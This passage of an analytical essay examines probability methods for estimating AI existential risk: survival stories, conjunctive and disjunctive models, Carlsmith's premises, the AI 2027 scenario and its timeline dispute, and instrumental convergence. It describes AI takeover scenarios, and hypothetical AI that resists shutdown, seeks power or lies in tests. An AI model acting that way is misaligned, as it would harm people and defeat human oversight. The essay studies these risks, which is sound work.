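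Another mistake is to leave unlisted paths out of the sum, which treats them as having no risk. Without "anything else", the total in the example is 18.5 percent. Some people try to fix this by scaling up the listed paths until their probabilities add up to 100 percent, which gives 21.8 percent. That assumes the unlisted paths are, on average, as dangerous as the listed ones. If we assume nothing about the unlisted paths, their conditional risk could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and overall risk anywhere from 18.5 to 33.5 percent.

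### Survival stories

Few researchers write out such sums. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative. Researchers disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. They usually convey uncertainty by discussing several scenarios, without an explicit probability model.

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), did calculate a probability, and they approached the problem from the other end by asking how humanity might survive. The case for danger, as they put it, has two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny as destruction. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could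 happen in four main ways:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight*: some powerful AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues think each story faces its own difficulties. Progress would have to plateau despite enormous investment, and even then, millions of human-level AI systems might be dangerous enough. A ban would require rivals in a race to stop together, though a bad accident might persuade them. Alignment would have to succeed despite competition for resources and AI systems' possible resistance to human control. Even AI that left Earth and ignored us wouldn't end the risk, because companies would go back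 to building systems they could use.

The paper covers the next few thousand years, so oversight has to keep working for that long. Small risks add up over that time. For instance, a steady 1 percent risk per century comes to about 26 percent over 3,000 years. This makes estimates for that whole period hard to compare with forecasts for 2100.

To calculate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Writing T, C, A and O for the four stories,

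P(D) = P(not T) × P(not C|not T) × P(not A|not T, not C) × P(not O|not T, not C, not A).

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails. The table shows five imaginary people's estimates of each story's chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
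|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

This calculation is a special case of the law of total probability. The moderate optimist gives a 50 percent chance to survival through a technical plateau, 25 percent to survival through a ban, 12.5 percent through alignment and 6.25 percent through oversight. The conditional risk is zero in each of those cases and 100 percent in the remaining case, which has a 6.25 percent chance.

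Multiplying the four stories' chances of failure magnifies disagreements about them. The pessimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and so thinks destruction is 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 times as likely. The paper mistakenly applies this factor to survival, where the two differ by a factor of only about three. Someone who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance of succeeding ends up with a risk between 32 and 81 percent, though the paper mistakenly gives the lower end as 24 percent.

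Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent. They argue that anyone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80 percent must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 percent to keep the risk from exceeding 5 percent. They consider this a demanding level of confidence, but giving alignment and oversight a 50 percent chance each is enough to reach it, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A person can therefore arrive at 5 percent without being especially confident in either one.

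The result also depends heavily on each individual estimate. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc disputes the case against the alignment story. Nation-states have goals that conflict with those of many people, and they usually seek power, but that alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. An AI could likewise want some power without wanting it at any cost. If this persuades the moderate optimist to raise the probability of the alignment story from 50 to 90 percent, the risk falls from 6.25 to 1.25 percent, below the 5 percent threshold.

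In replies published in December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges need only make alignment less likely, not prove that it will fail. They add that states deter one another because their powers are comparable, whereas people might have no way to deter a superintelligence. That is a fair answer to the comparison with states, but a wide range of estimates for the probability of alignment is still reasonable.

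### Development paths hidden inside the stories

The alignment and oversight stories don't specify a kind of AI, so anyone who assigns each a single probability of failure is averaging over development paths. Multiplying those averages can give the wrong answer if the kind of AI affects both probabilities. Suppose powerful AI is equally likely to be of an easy kind, where alignment and oversight each have a 20 percent chance of failing, or a hard kind, where each has an 80 percent chance. If the two failures are otherwise independent, the chance that both happen is 4 percent with the easy kind and 64 percent with the hard kind, which averages to 34 percent. Multiplying the average failure rates, which are 50 percent each, would give 25 percent.

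The formula in *AI Survival Stories* allows for this because it uses the probability that oversight fails given that alignment has already failed. That failure is evidence that the AI is of the hard kind, which raises the chance that oversight fails from 50 to 68 percent. But people may enter 50 percent anyway. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example of assuming independence. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. But if a single flaw defeats all ten whenever it defeats one, they fail together 10 percent of the time.

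Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a similar dependence between the stories themselves. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose half the chance of successful oversight relies on aligned AI. If alignment fails, that half disappears, so the moderate optimist should give oversight 25 percent instead of 50, and the risk rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 percent. If the chance of successful oversight is split equally among methods that need aligned AI, methods that amount to a ban on research, and methods that need neither, the risk is about 10.4 percent. Grossi keeps the original formula and changes only the probability given to oversight. This change matters for everyone who chose 50 percent because they had no idea, but a person who had really imagined a world without a ban or aligned AI before choosing 50 percent would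 have no reason to revise it.

### Upper and lower bounds

The philosopher Leonard Dung responded to the paper in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, arguing that a method based on survival stories tends to overestimate the risk because any list of them may leave some out. Arguments for catastrophe tend to underestimate it, because each describes only some of the ways things could go wrong. Dung therefore proposes using both, with survival stories as an upper bound on the risk and arguments for catastrophe as a lower bound.

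Dung's example of a missing story is a "multipolar" world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and outside human control. Each might be unable to destroy humanity because the others would stop it, much as no single person can destroy humanity today. Cappelen and colleagues had classed such worlds as a form of oversight. Dung answers that this classification doesn't help if nobody considered such worlds when choosing a probability for oversight. For the same reason, adding an "everything else" story makes the list formally complete but doesn't improve the estimate.

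In the three-path example, brain-like AI alone contributes 12.5 percentage points of risk, so overall risk must be at least 12.5 percent. Adding language-model agents raises this lower bound to 18.5 percent. There is also a 54 percent chance that AI develops through language-model agents and humanity avoids catastrophe, and a 12.5 percent chance that it develops through brain-like AI and humanity avoids catastrophe. These add up to 66.5 percent, so overall risk can't exceed 33.5 percent. The 15-point gap between the bounds equals the probability of the paths we haven't examined. Examining one of those paths would raise the lower bound and reduce the upper bound.

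These bounds are valid only if the estimates behind them are right. Suppose one argument gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI and another gives 8 percent for deliberate misuse. Adding them gives 18 percent, but if 3 points of each come from the same scenario, in which terrorists release a misaligned AI on purpose, the correct total is 15 percent. Dung allows for this by requiring that each argument's probability exclude the cases already counted. But removing overlaps doesn't fix a bad estimate. If the true chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is 4 percent, the combined risk from misalignment and misuse can't be more than 12 percent, and the supposed lower bound of 15 percent may be higher than the true overall risk.

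An upper bound can fail in the same way. If the moderate optimist is too hopeful about oversight, the true risk may be higher than 6.25 percent even though the list omits some survival stories. Another problem, which Kate Vredenburgh raises in a separate commentary, is that the calculation assumes humanity is safe once one story comes true. If risk accumulates as ordinary AI weakens institutions, in the way Kasirzadeh describes, a catastrophe could still follow a technical plateau. If the moderate optimist gave that catastrophe a 10 percent chance after a plateau, the total would rise by 5 points to 11.25 percent.

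Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI is powerful enough to cause extinction, even over hundreds of years, then by their definition a technical plateau hasn't occurred. This preserves the upper bound, but it also makes a technical plateau less likely, because AI now has to remain too weak to cause slow disasters as well as sudden ones. Anyone who chose 50 percent with only superintelligence in mind would have to reconsider that estimate. Dung's complaint about oversight applies here too, since redefining a story to include a case doesn't help if the probability stays the same.

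Dung also suggests using the bounds to check for mistakes. If a person's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. For example, nobody can consistently accept both the catastrophe arguments' lower bound of 15 percent and the moderate optimist's upper bound of 6.25 percent, if both cover the same period and the same kinds of catastrophe. The check is useful because it makes people work through both kinds of story, when they may otherwise favor whichever one they are thinking about. It can't detect errors that leave the lower bound below the upper one.

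In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle and are happy to add multipolar worlds as a fifth story. They aren't sure that such worlds are safer. The many AI systems might bargain, leaving aligned ones with a share of the world's resources, or they might fight. Misaligned systems might also be able to destroy humanity despite the others.

They doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. An unforeseen reason could always come up, but if the friend stays away, the reason will probably be on the list. Such a list is reliable for parties because people have been to many of them and know why guests don't come. Nobody has seen extremely powerful AI arrive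 in any world, so there is much less reason to trust a similar list for AI.

### When the odds are unknown

Grossi doubts that anyone can put a number on what the list leaves out. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they aren't, as when someone doesn't know what game they are playing. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives the example of a space shuttle's O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The analysis gave too little weight to how the seals would behave at launch temperatures outside the range it covered, and more careful work within the same model wouldn't have revealed the problem.

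For survival stories, Grossi supposes that the moderate optimist adds one more layer for everything unforeseen. If that layer has a 50 percent chance of saving humanity, the risk halves from 6.25 to 3.125 percent. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50 percent chance, the risk falls to 0.39 percent. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, though both rest on the same ignorance. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for choosing a number, or even a range, for the unforeseen stories, and that any estimate of the total must be conditional on them.

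History supports some of this pessimism. Grossi notes that engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and that Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. But the factor of eight comes from giving every imagined story a 50 percent chance. Someone can think that four unforeseen rescues might exist without giving each one a probability that high.

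Grossi also questions whether the layers stay fixed while people act on them. After nuclear accidents, governments and investors cut back on reactor research, which may have left the world relying on older and less safe designs. An attempted ban on AI research could have a similar effect. If funding stopped and self-improving systems still led to powerful AI, the methods for overseeing it would be out of date. A failed ban could therefore leave people in more danger than never attempting one. The formula can represent this only if the user asks *why* the cultural plateau failed before estimating the chances of alignment and oversight.

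The replies by Cappelen and colleagues don't address Grossi's objections. For the three-path example, a partial answer is to keep the risk on the unlisted paths as a variable. If u is the conditional risk on those paths, overall risk is 18.5 percent + 0.15 × u. Two readers who accept the other figures can then see that they disagree only about u. This still assumes that the chance of an unlisted path is 15 percent. If it were 30 percent, and the listed paths kept their relative probabilities, overall risk could be anywhere from about 15 to 45 percent. Studying what might be missing from the list could then narrow the estimate more than another argument about brain-like AI would.

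## Does each added assumption make an argument weaker?

Adding an assumption to a story about the future can't make the story more probable, and usually makes it less so. It also weakens the argument if the conclusion needs the assumption, because then one more thing has to happen. But some assumptions only illustrate how something could happen, and the conclusion can still be true if they are wrong.

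### The conjunction rule

For any two claims A and B, P(A and B) can't be higher than P(A), because every case in which both are true is a case in which A is true. If brain-like AI has a 25 percent chance of coming first and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of coming from a single secret laboratory, the chance of both is 5 percent.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this perhaps the simplest law of probability and showed that people readily break it. They described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011), 85 percent chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well a description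 fits instead of working out a probability, and the second description fits Linda better.

Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another experiment rules out that kind of misreading. One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the first as "a break in relations without an invasion".

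The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break that they might not have thought of. Raising their estimate in response was sensible, but they should then have raised their estimate of a break for any reason by at least as much. A reader can likewise learn from a detailed AI scenario that catastrophe is more likely than they had thought, but the scenario itself is still less likely than catastrophe in general.

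### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best known attempt to build a risk estimate out of separate assumptions. It covers the years up to 2070 and has six premises, which in simplified form are:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them.
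2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but are still attractive to use.
4. Some systems that people put to use do seek power in this way, and cause great damage.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

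Carlsmith multiplied the six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises being true, and got about 5 percent. If all six were equal, each would be about 61 percent, since 0.61 to the sixth power is about 0.05. A person can therefore think every step is more likely than not and still give the conclusion a low probability.

The total is also very sensitive to the inputs. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. If all six factors were equal, raising each from 46 to 86 percent would produce the same change, and two thoughtful people could easily differ by that much.

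Carlsmith worried that the number of premises might affect the answer, and tried a version with three: that the systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and that the dangerous ones disempower people on a catastrophic scale. This also gave about 5 percent, although three equal factors would each have to be about 37 percent to produce that result, compared with 61 percent for six. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much to prevent bias in someone already used to thinking in six steps. A better check would be to give each version to different people, as in the experiment about Poland.

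None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions language models, brain-like AI or a sudden jump in ability, but their probabilities can depend on the development path. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini later used Carlsmith's numbers to argue that one kind of AI would be safer.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against estimates built this way. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each. Six 50 percent chances multiply to about 1.6 percent.

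By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to do, at 75 percent. That works out to about 87 percent for each remaining stage.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid, but people can get too low a result by putting in the wrong numbers. First, they forget to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and won early primaries is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the later stages should be higher. Second, people are reluctant to write down 95 or 99 percent, even for a step that is nearly certain, and each 80 percent they use instead shrinks the product. Third,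 they may treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

Small errors compound when the factors are multiplied. If Carlsmith's six factors were equal and each was 10 percentage points too low, the right answer would be about 12.5 percent instead of 5.

Assuming that the earlier steps have happened can also lower the probability of a later one. If AI systems have already sought power and caused enormous damage, as the fourth premise requires, then developers evidently failed to notice the problem or went ahead anyway, which suggests they may fail again. But the damage might also frighten governments into shutting such systems down. Yudkowsky's warning is a good reason to estimate each stage as if the earlier ones had happened, but doing so could move the estimate either way.

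Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used stages to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman denies that he listed extra stages because he wanted to be sceptical. He says he wanted cryonics to work, chose a threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it. He also thinks stages are useful because people often underestimate how much can go wrong with a plan, and stages make them consider steps they would otherwise skip.

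Two examples, chosen because they seemed to have gone wrong, can't show whether stage-by-stage estimates are worse than other estimates. Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. The case against Silver's figures doesn't rest on the outcome alone, since they were far below the market's even after four stages, but it comes from only one election.

### Many routes to the same end

Carlsmith's model is *conjunctive*, in the terms of *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, because disaster happens only if several conditions all hold. In a *disjunctive* model any one condition is enough, so each added condition can only raise the probability of disaster.

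Kaj Sotala, an AI risk researcher, makes a disjunctive case, in which any of several paths could lead to catastrophe. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) complains that most discussion is about one scenario, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, varies each part of that story. There might be one AI or many. An AI might turn against people at different times and gain independence in different ways, and it might become dangerous through a few crucial abilities long before it was superintelligent.

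Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who put the chance of ruin above 90 percent, argued in a 2022 essay that ruin is likely because most possible outcomes are ruinous and few allow survival. Readers had assumed he thought humanity would, by bad luck, end up in one of a few bad outcomes. On his view, the conjunction rule lowers the probability of survival. If survival needs three things to go right, and each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of survival is 12.5 percent.

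The combined risk from several routes depends on how much they overlap. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe.

| How the routes are related | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 10% + 10% + 10% = 30% |
| Independent | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27.1% |
| All three happen in exactly the same cases | 10% |

Real routes are likely to fall between the last two rows, because they often share an assumption. Suppose all three routes require powerful AI to be misaligned, which has a 20 percent chance. If it is misaligned, each route has a 50 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, independently of the others. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the total chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 17.5 percent. Adding more routes that share this assumption can't raise the total above 20 percent.

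Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, lists four ways AI might gain a decisive advantage over people and says that they aren't mutually exclusive. For example, an AI might gradually gain a great deal of power as people hand over more of the economy, then find a way to make itself far more powerful. Adding up the probabilities of the four ways would count that case twice.

A list of routes can mislead in the same way as a list of stages. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people find middling probabilities reasonable, so anyone who splits an event into enough alternatives can make it look likely. Ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a 40 percent chance of at least one occurring. If each route's chance is really 1 percent, the total is under 10 percent, but few readers can tell such small probabilities apart.

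*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* acknowledges that both kinds of model are simplifications. For example, a disaster might happen if two conditions are both true, or if a third is. If the three are independent and have probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, the chance of disaster is 20 + 10 − 2 = 28 percent. Someone unsure which form to use can estimate the risk both ways, as a chain of things that must go wrong and as a chain of things that must go right. The first gives the chance of catastrophe and the second gives the chance of survival, so the two should total 100 percent. If they don't, the wording has influenced at least one of the estimates.

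### A detailed scenario: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells an unusually detailed story about AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains language-model agents that are especially good at AI research. These agents speed up the development of their successors, and during 2027 AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors and is racing a Chinese company, DeepCent. In one ending, a slowdown leads to a carefully managed future, while in the other the race continues and a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone.

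The story therefore assumes a particular kind of AI, a particular way of training it, a very fast pace and a small number of leading companies. It also specifies dates, prices and what the advertisements will look like. By the conjunction rule, the chance that all of this happens is close to zero.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "one of many possible futures" and compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go. They say they attempted it anyway because writing out the whole story made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and because concrete predictions let other people judge later who was right. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that many people said AI might take over but few had worked out what that would look like.

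According to a note added to AI 2027 in November 2025, 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a project has three independent steps, each with a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking four. Choosing the most likely length for each step produces a three-year story, but the chance that all three steps go that fast is only 21.6 percent, and the project's median length is six years. A story built from the most likely next steps tends to run too fast because delays can be long while time savings are limited.

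### The dispute over the timeline model

The scenario came with a computer model forecasting when AI would become a "superhuman coder". A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The model relies on *time horizons*, measured by the evaluation nonprofit METR. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

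In one version of the model, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double, and every later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The starting value makes no difference to that date. A Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model, which also includes other growth curves, still gave a median date of 2035 for superhuman coders and a most likely date in 2026.

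Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. They fit about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With so few points and at least six adjustable numbers, the data couldn't rule out either curve. A widely shared graph, presented as the scenario's prediction, didn't come from the model.

Lifland, answering for Kokotajlo as well, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, promised corrections and paid titotal a $500 reward. He defended the model's basic approach, arguing that some of the most important influences on AI progress lack good data and that it is better to estimate them than to leave them out. He added that readers who rejected accelerating time horizons but accepted the rest of the model should still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10 percent.

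Titotal's criticism shows that the model's dates came mostly from its authors' judgement, so the simulations added much less support than they seemed to. It doesn't show that their judgement was bad. Their predictions are better evidence of how good it was.

### How the predictions have fared

The AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion for the leading company. The best score on a coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, rather than the predicted three to nine. The 65 percent figure comes from averaging the predictions by category, which the project preferred because 7 of the 15 were about computing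 power. Averaging them individually gives 75 percent.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent by August 2026. The political predictions for mid-2026 had done worse. In the story, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, but as far as the team could tell, this had not happened. The team also judged that leading American companies weren't yet secure against the attackers they were supposed to be able to keep out, and that the largest numerical miss was public attention to AI. A later analysis by MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), found the same pattern, with good predictions about revenue, power use, coding and hacking and poor ones about society and regulation.

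An outside team from the forecasting company FutureSearch studied the model before publication and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the same period, so the scenario's forecast compares well with the alternatives even though progress ran at three-quarters of the predicted speed.

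The authors' own forecasts moved much later during 2025 and then much earlier in 2026. The table shows Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The April figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

| Time of forecast | Median date | Main reasons for the change |
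|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Time horizons were growing faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | New methods based on programmers' speed and company revenue gave similar dates |

In August, Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that it would take until October 2070 or later. Even people who had written the same scenario and used the same model disagreed by more than two years.

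The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the increase. Together, these figures imply that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent.

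The evidence for this revision has gaps. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be. METR also removed from the public report the details behind its judgement that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change. If the estimate is right, the model was wrong in the opposite direction from the one its critics expected. That would support the authors' worry about speed but not their method of calculating it.

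### When detail is a fault

A detail weakens an argument if the conclusion fails without it. Suppose a scenario has twenty independent details, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is about 12 percent. If the conclusion depends on only three of them, the chance that those three are right is about 73 percent, and disproving one of the other seventeen does not weaken the argument.

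*AI 2027* contains both kinds of assumption. Nothing later in the story depends on early AI agents ordering burritos. The lead of three to nine months matters more, because a company that is well ahead can pause without losing its lead, while one that is two months ahead may not be able to. Since the real race is closer, the hopeful ending probably needs an agreement between companies or governments. The scenario also includes a Chinese national project that has not appeared. If its absence means less pressure to race, the hopeful ending becomes more likely. Neither error is a reason to reject the whole scenario, but both change the odds of its endings.

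Detail is also a fault when it persuades without adding evidence. Readers who follow OpenBrain month by month may come to see its future as *the* future, and accurate early chapters can make the last one seem more credible than it is. So far, the predictions that came true have mostly been about how fast AI would develop and who would pay for it. They raise P(path) but give much less evidence about P(D|path), the chance that AI developed this way would kill everyone.

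The scenario did make a few earlier predictions about misalignment. It said that the AI of late 2025 would flatter its users and sometimes lie in staged tests, but that real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. The AI Futures Project listed one possible counterexample, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but couldn't decide whether users had provoked it, and the prediction was worded too loosely to settle the matter. More clearly worded predictions about misalignment, dated well before the catastrophe, would test the part of the argument that matters most. A claim that AI will somehow end badly is less exposed to the conjunction rule because it assumes less, but nobody can check it in time to act on the result.

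## Are there risk arguments that hold whichever path is taken?

Some arguments about AI risk hold on almost any development path, but they only give reason to think that very capable AI could be dangerous. Showing that a catastrophe is likely requires further premises, and most of these are more plausible on some paths than on others.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the most influential argument of this kind in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It combines two theses.

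According to the *orthogonality thesis*, "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, one an agent pursues for its own sake. There are small exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that badly wanted to be stupid and could modify itself would soon make itself less intelligent.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis allows that some goals are irrational or immoral. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will come on a Tuesday. He might be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning ways to move his pain to Tuesdays.

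According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some things are useful for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to stop people from switching it off and to acquire more computers. Even a modest goal might not limit an AI's use for more resources, since an AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to count them again and then check the count.

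Bostrom also describes agents that wouldn't pursue these things. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Similarly, a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself.

The two theses don't depend on how an AI came to exist, so they apply to language models, brain-like AI and emulations alike. In the paper, Bostrom concludes from them that people "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share human values, or that one with a harmless-sounding goal will leave them alone. An AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi, for example, might cooperate with people while that served its goal, and turn on them once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

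That is a warning about what could happen. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easy they would be to build. At least four more things must be true for a catastrophe to follow. The table pairs each with a development path on which it is especially doubtful.

| What must also be true | A path on which it is doubtful |
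|---|---|
| The AI pursues final goals of its own over long periods | AI consists of services that each perform a limited task |
| Its goals conflict with people's survival or control | AI copies a human brain and keeps that person's motives |
| Seizing power is worth the cost and risk to the AI | Many AI systems of similar strength keep one another in check |
| The attempt succeeds | AI improves slowly enough for people to notice and correct early failures |

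Bostrom suggests that an emulation might inherit a person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. He also warns that rival superintelligences would complicate the convergence thesis in ways nobody fully understands. All four premises could be true on any of these paths, but a careful reader will assign them different probabilities on different paths. The full argument for catastrophe therefore depends on the path, even though neither thesis does.

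### Would an AI with random desires seek power?

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom went further and sketched an argument that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligent machines. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests this argument with decision theory and points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An AI that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to take over the world first, because that would delay the milk. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also separates the claim that something would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue it, both of which are part of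 Bostrom's thesis. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

A defender might answer that a superintelligence could get power with little sacrifice. Gallow replies that a sacrifice is something the agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the agent's desires. The reply goes a little too far, because greater ability raises the chance of success whatever the agent wants. Still, whether success is worth the delay depends on the goal, as in the milk example.

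Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. Each way the world could turn out, W, has a score D(W) for how well it satisfies her desires, and Gallow draws these scores at random. Every world has the same expected score, a score above that value is as likely as one equally far below it, and knowing one world's score reveals nothing about another's. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility,

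EU(A) = P_A(W₁) × D(W₁) + P_A(W₂) × D(W₂) + …,

where P_A(W) is the probability she gives to W, supposing that she does A.

On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If her only options were to exterminate humanity or take up gardening, she would have a 50 percent chance of choosing extermination. Gallow proves that when Sia has n acts to choose from, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one. This minimum is 25 percent for three acts but only about 0.2 percent for ten.

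With three or more options, some acts become more likely than others, and Gallow finds three tendencies:

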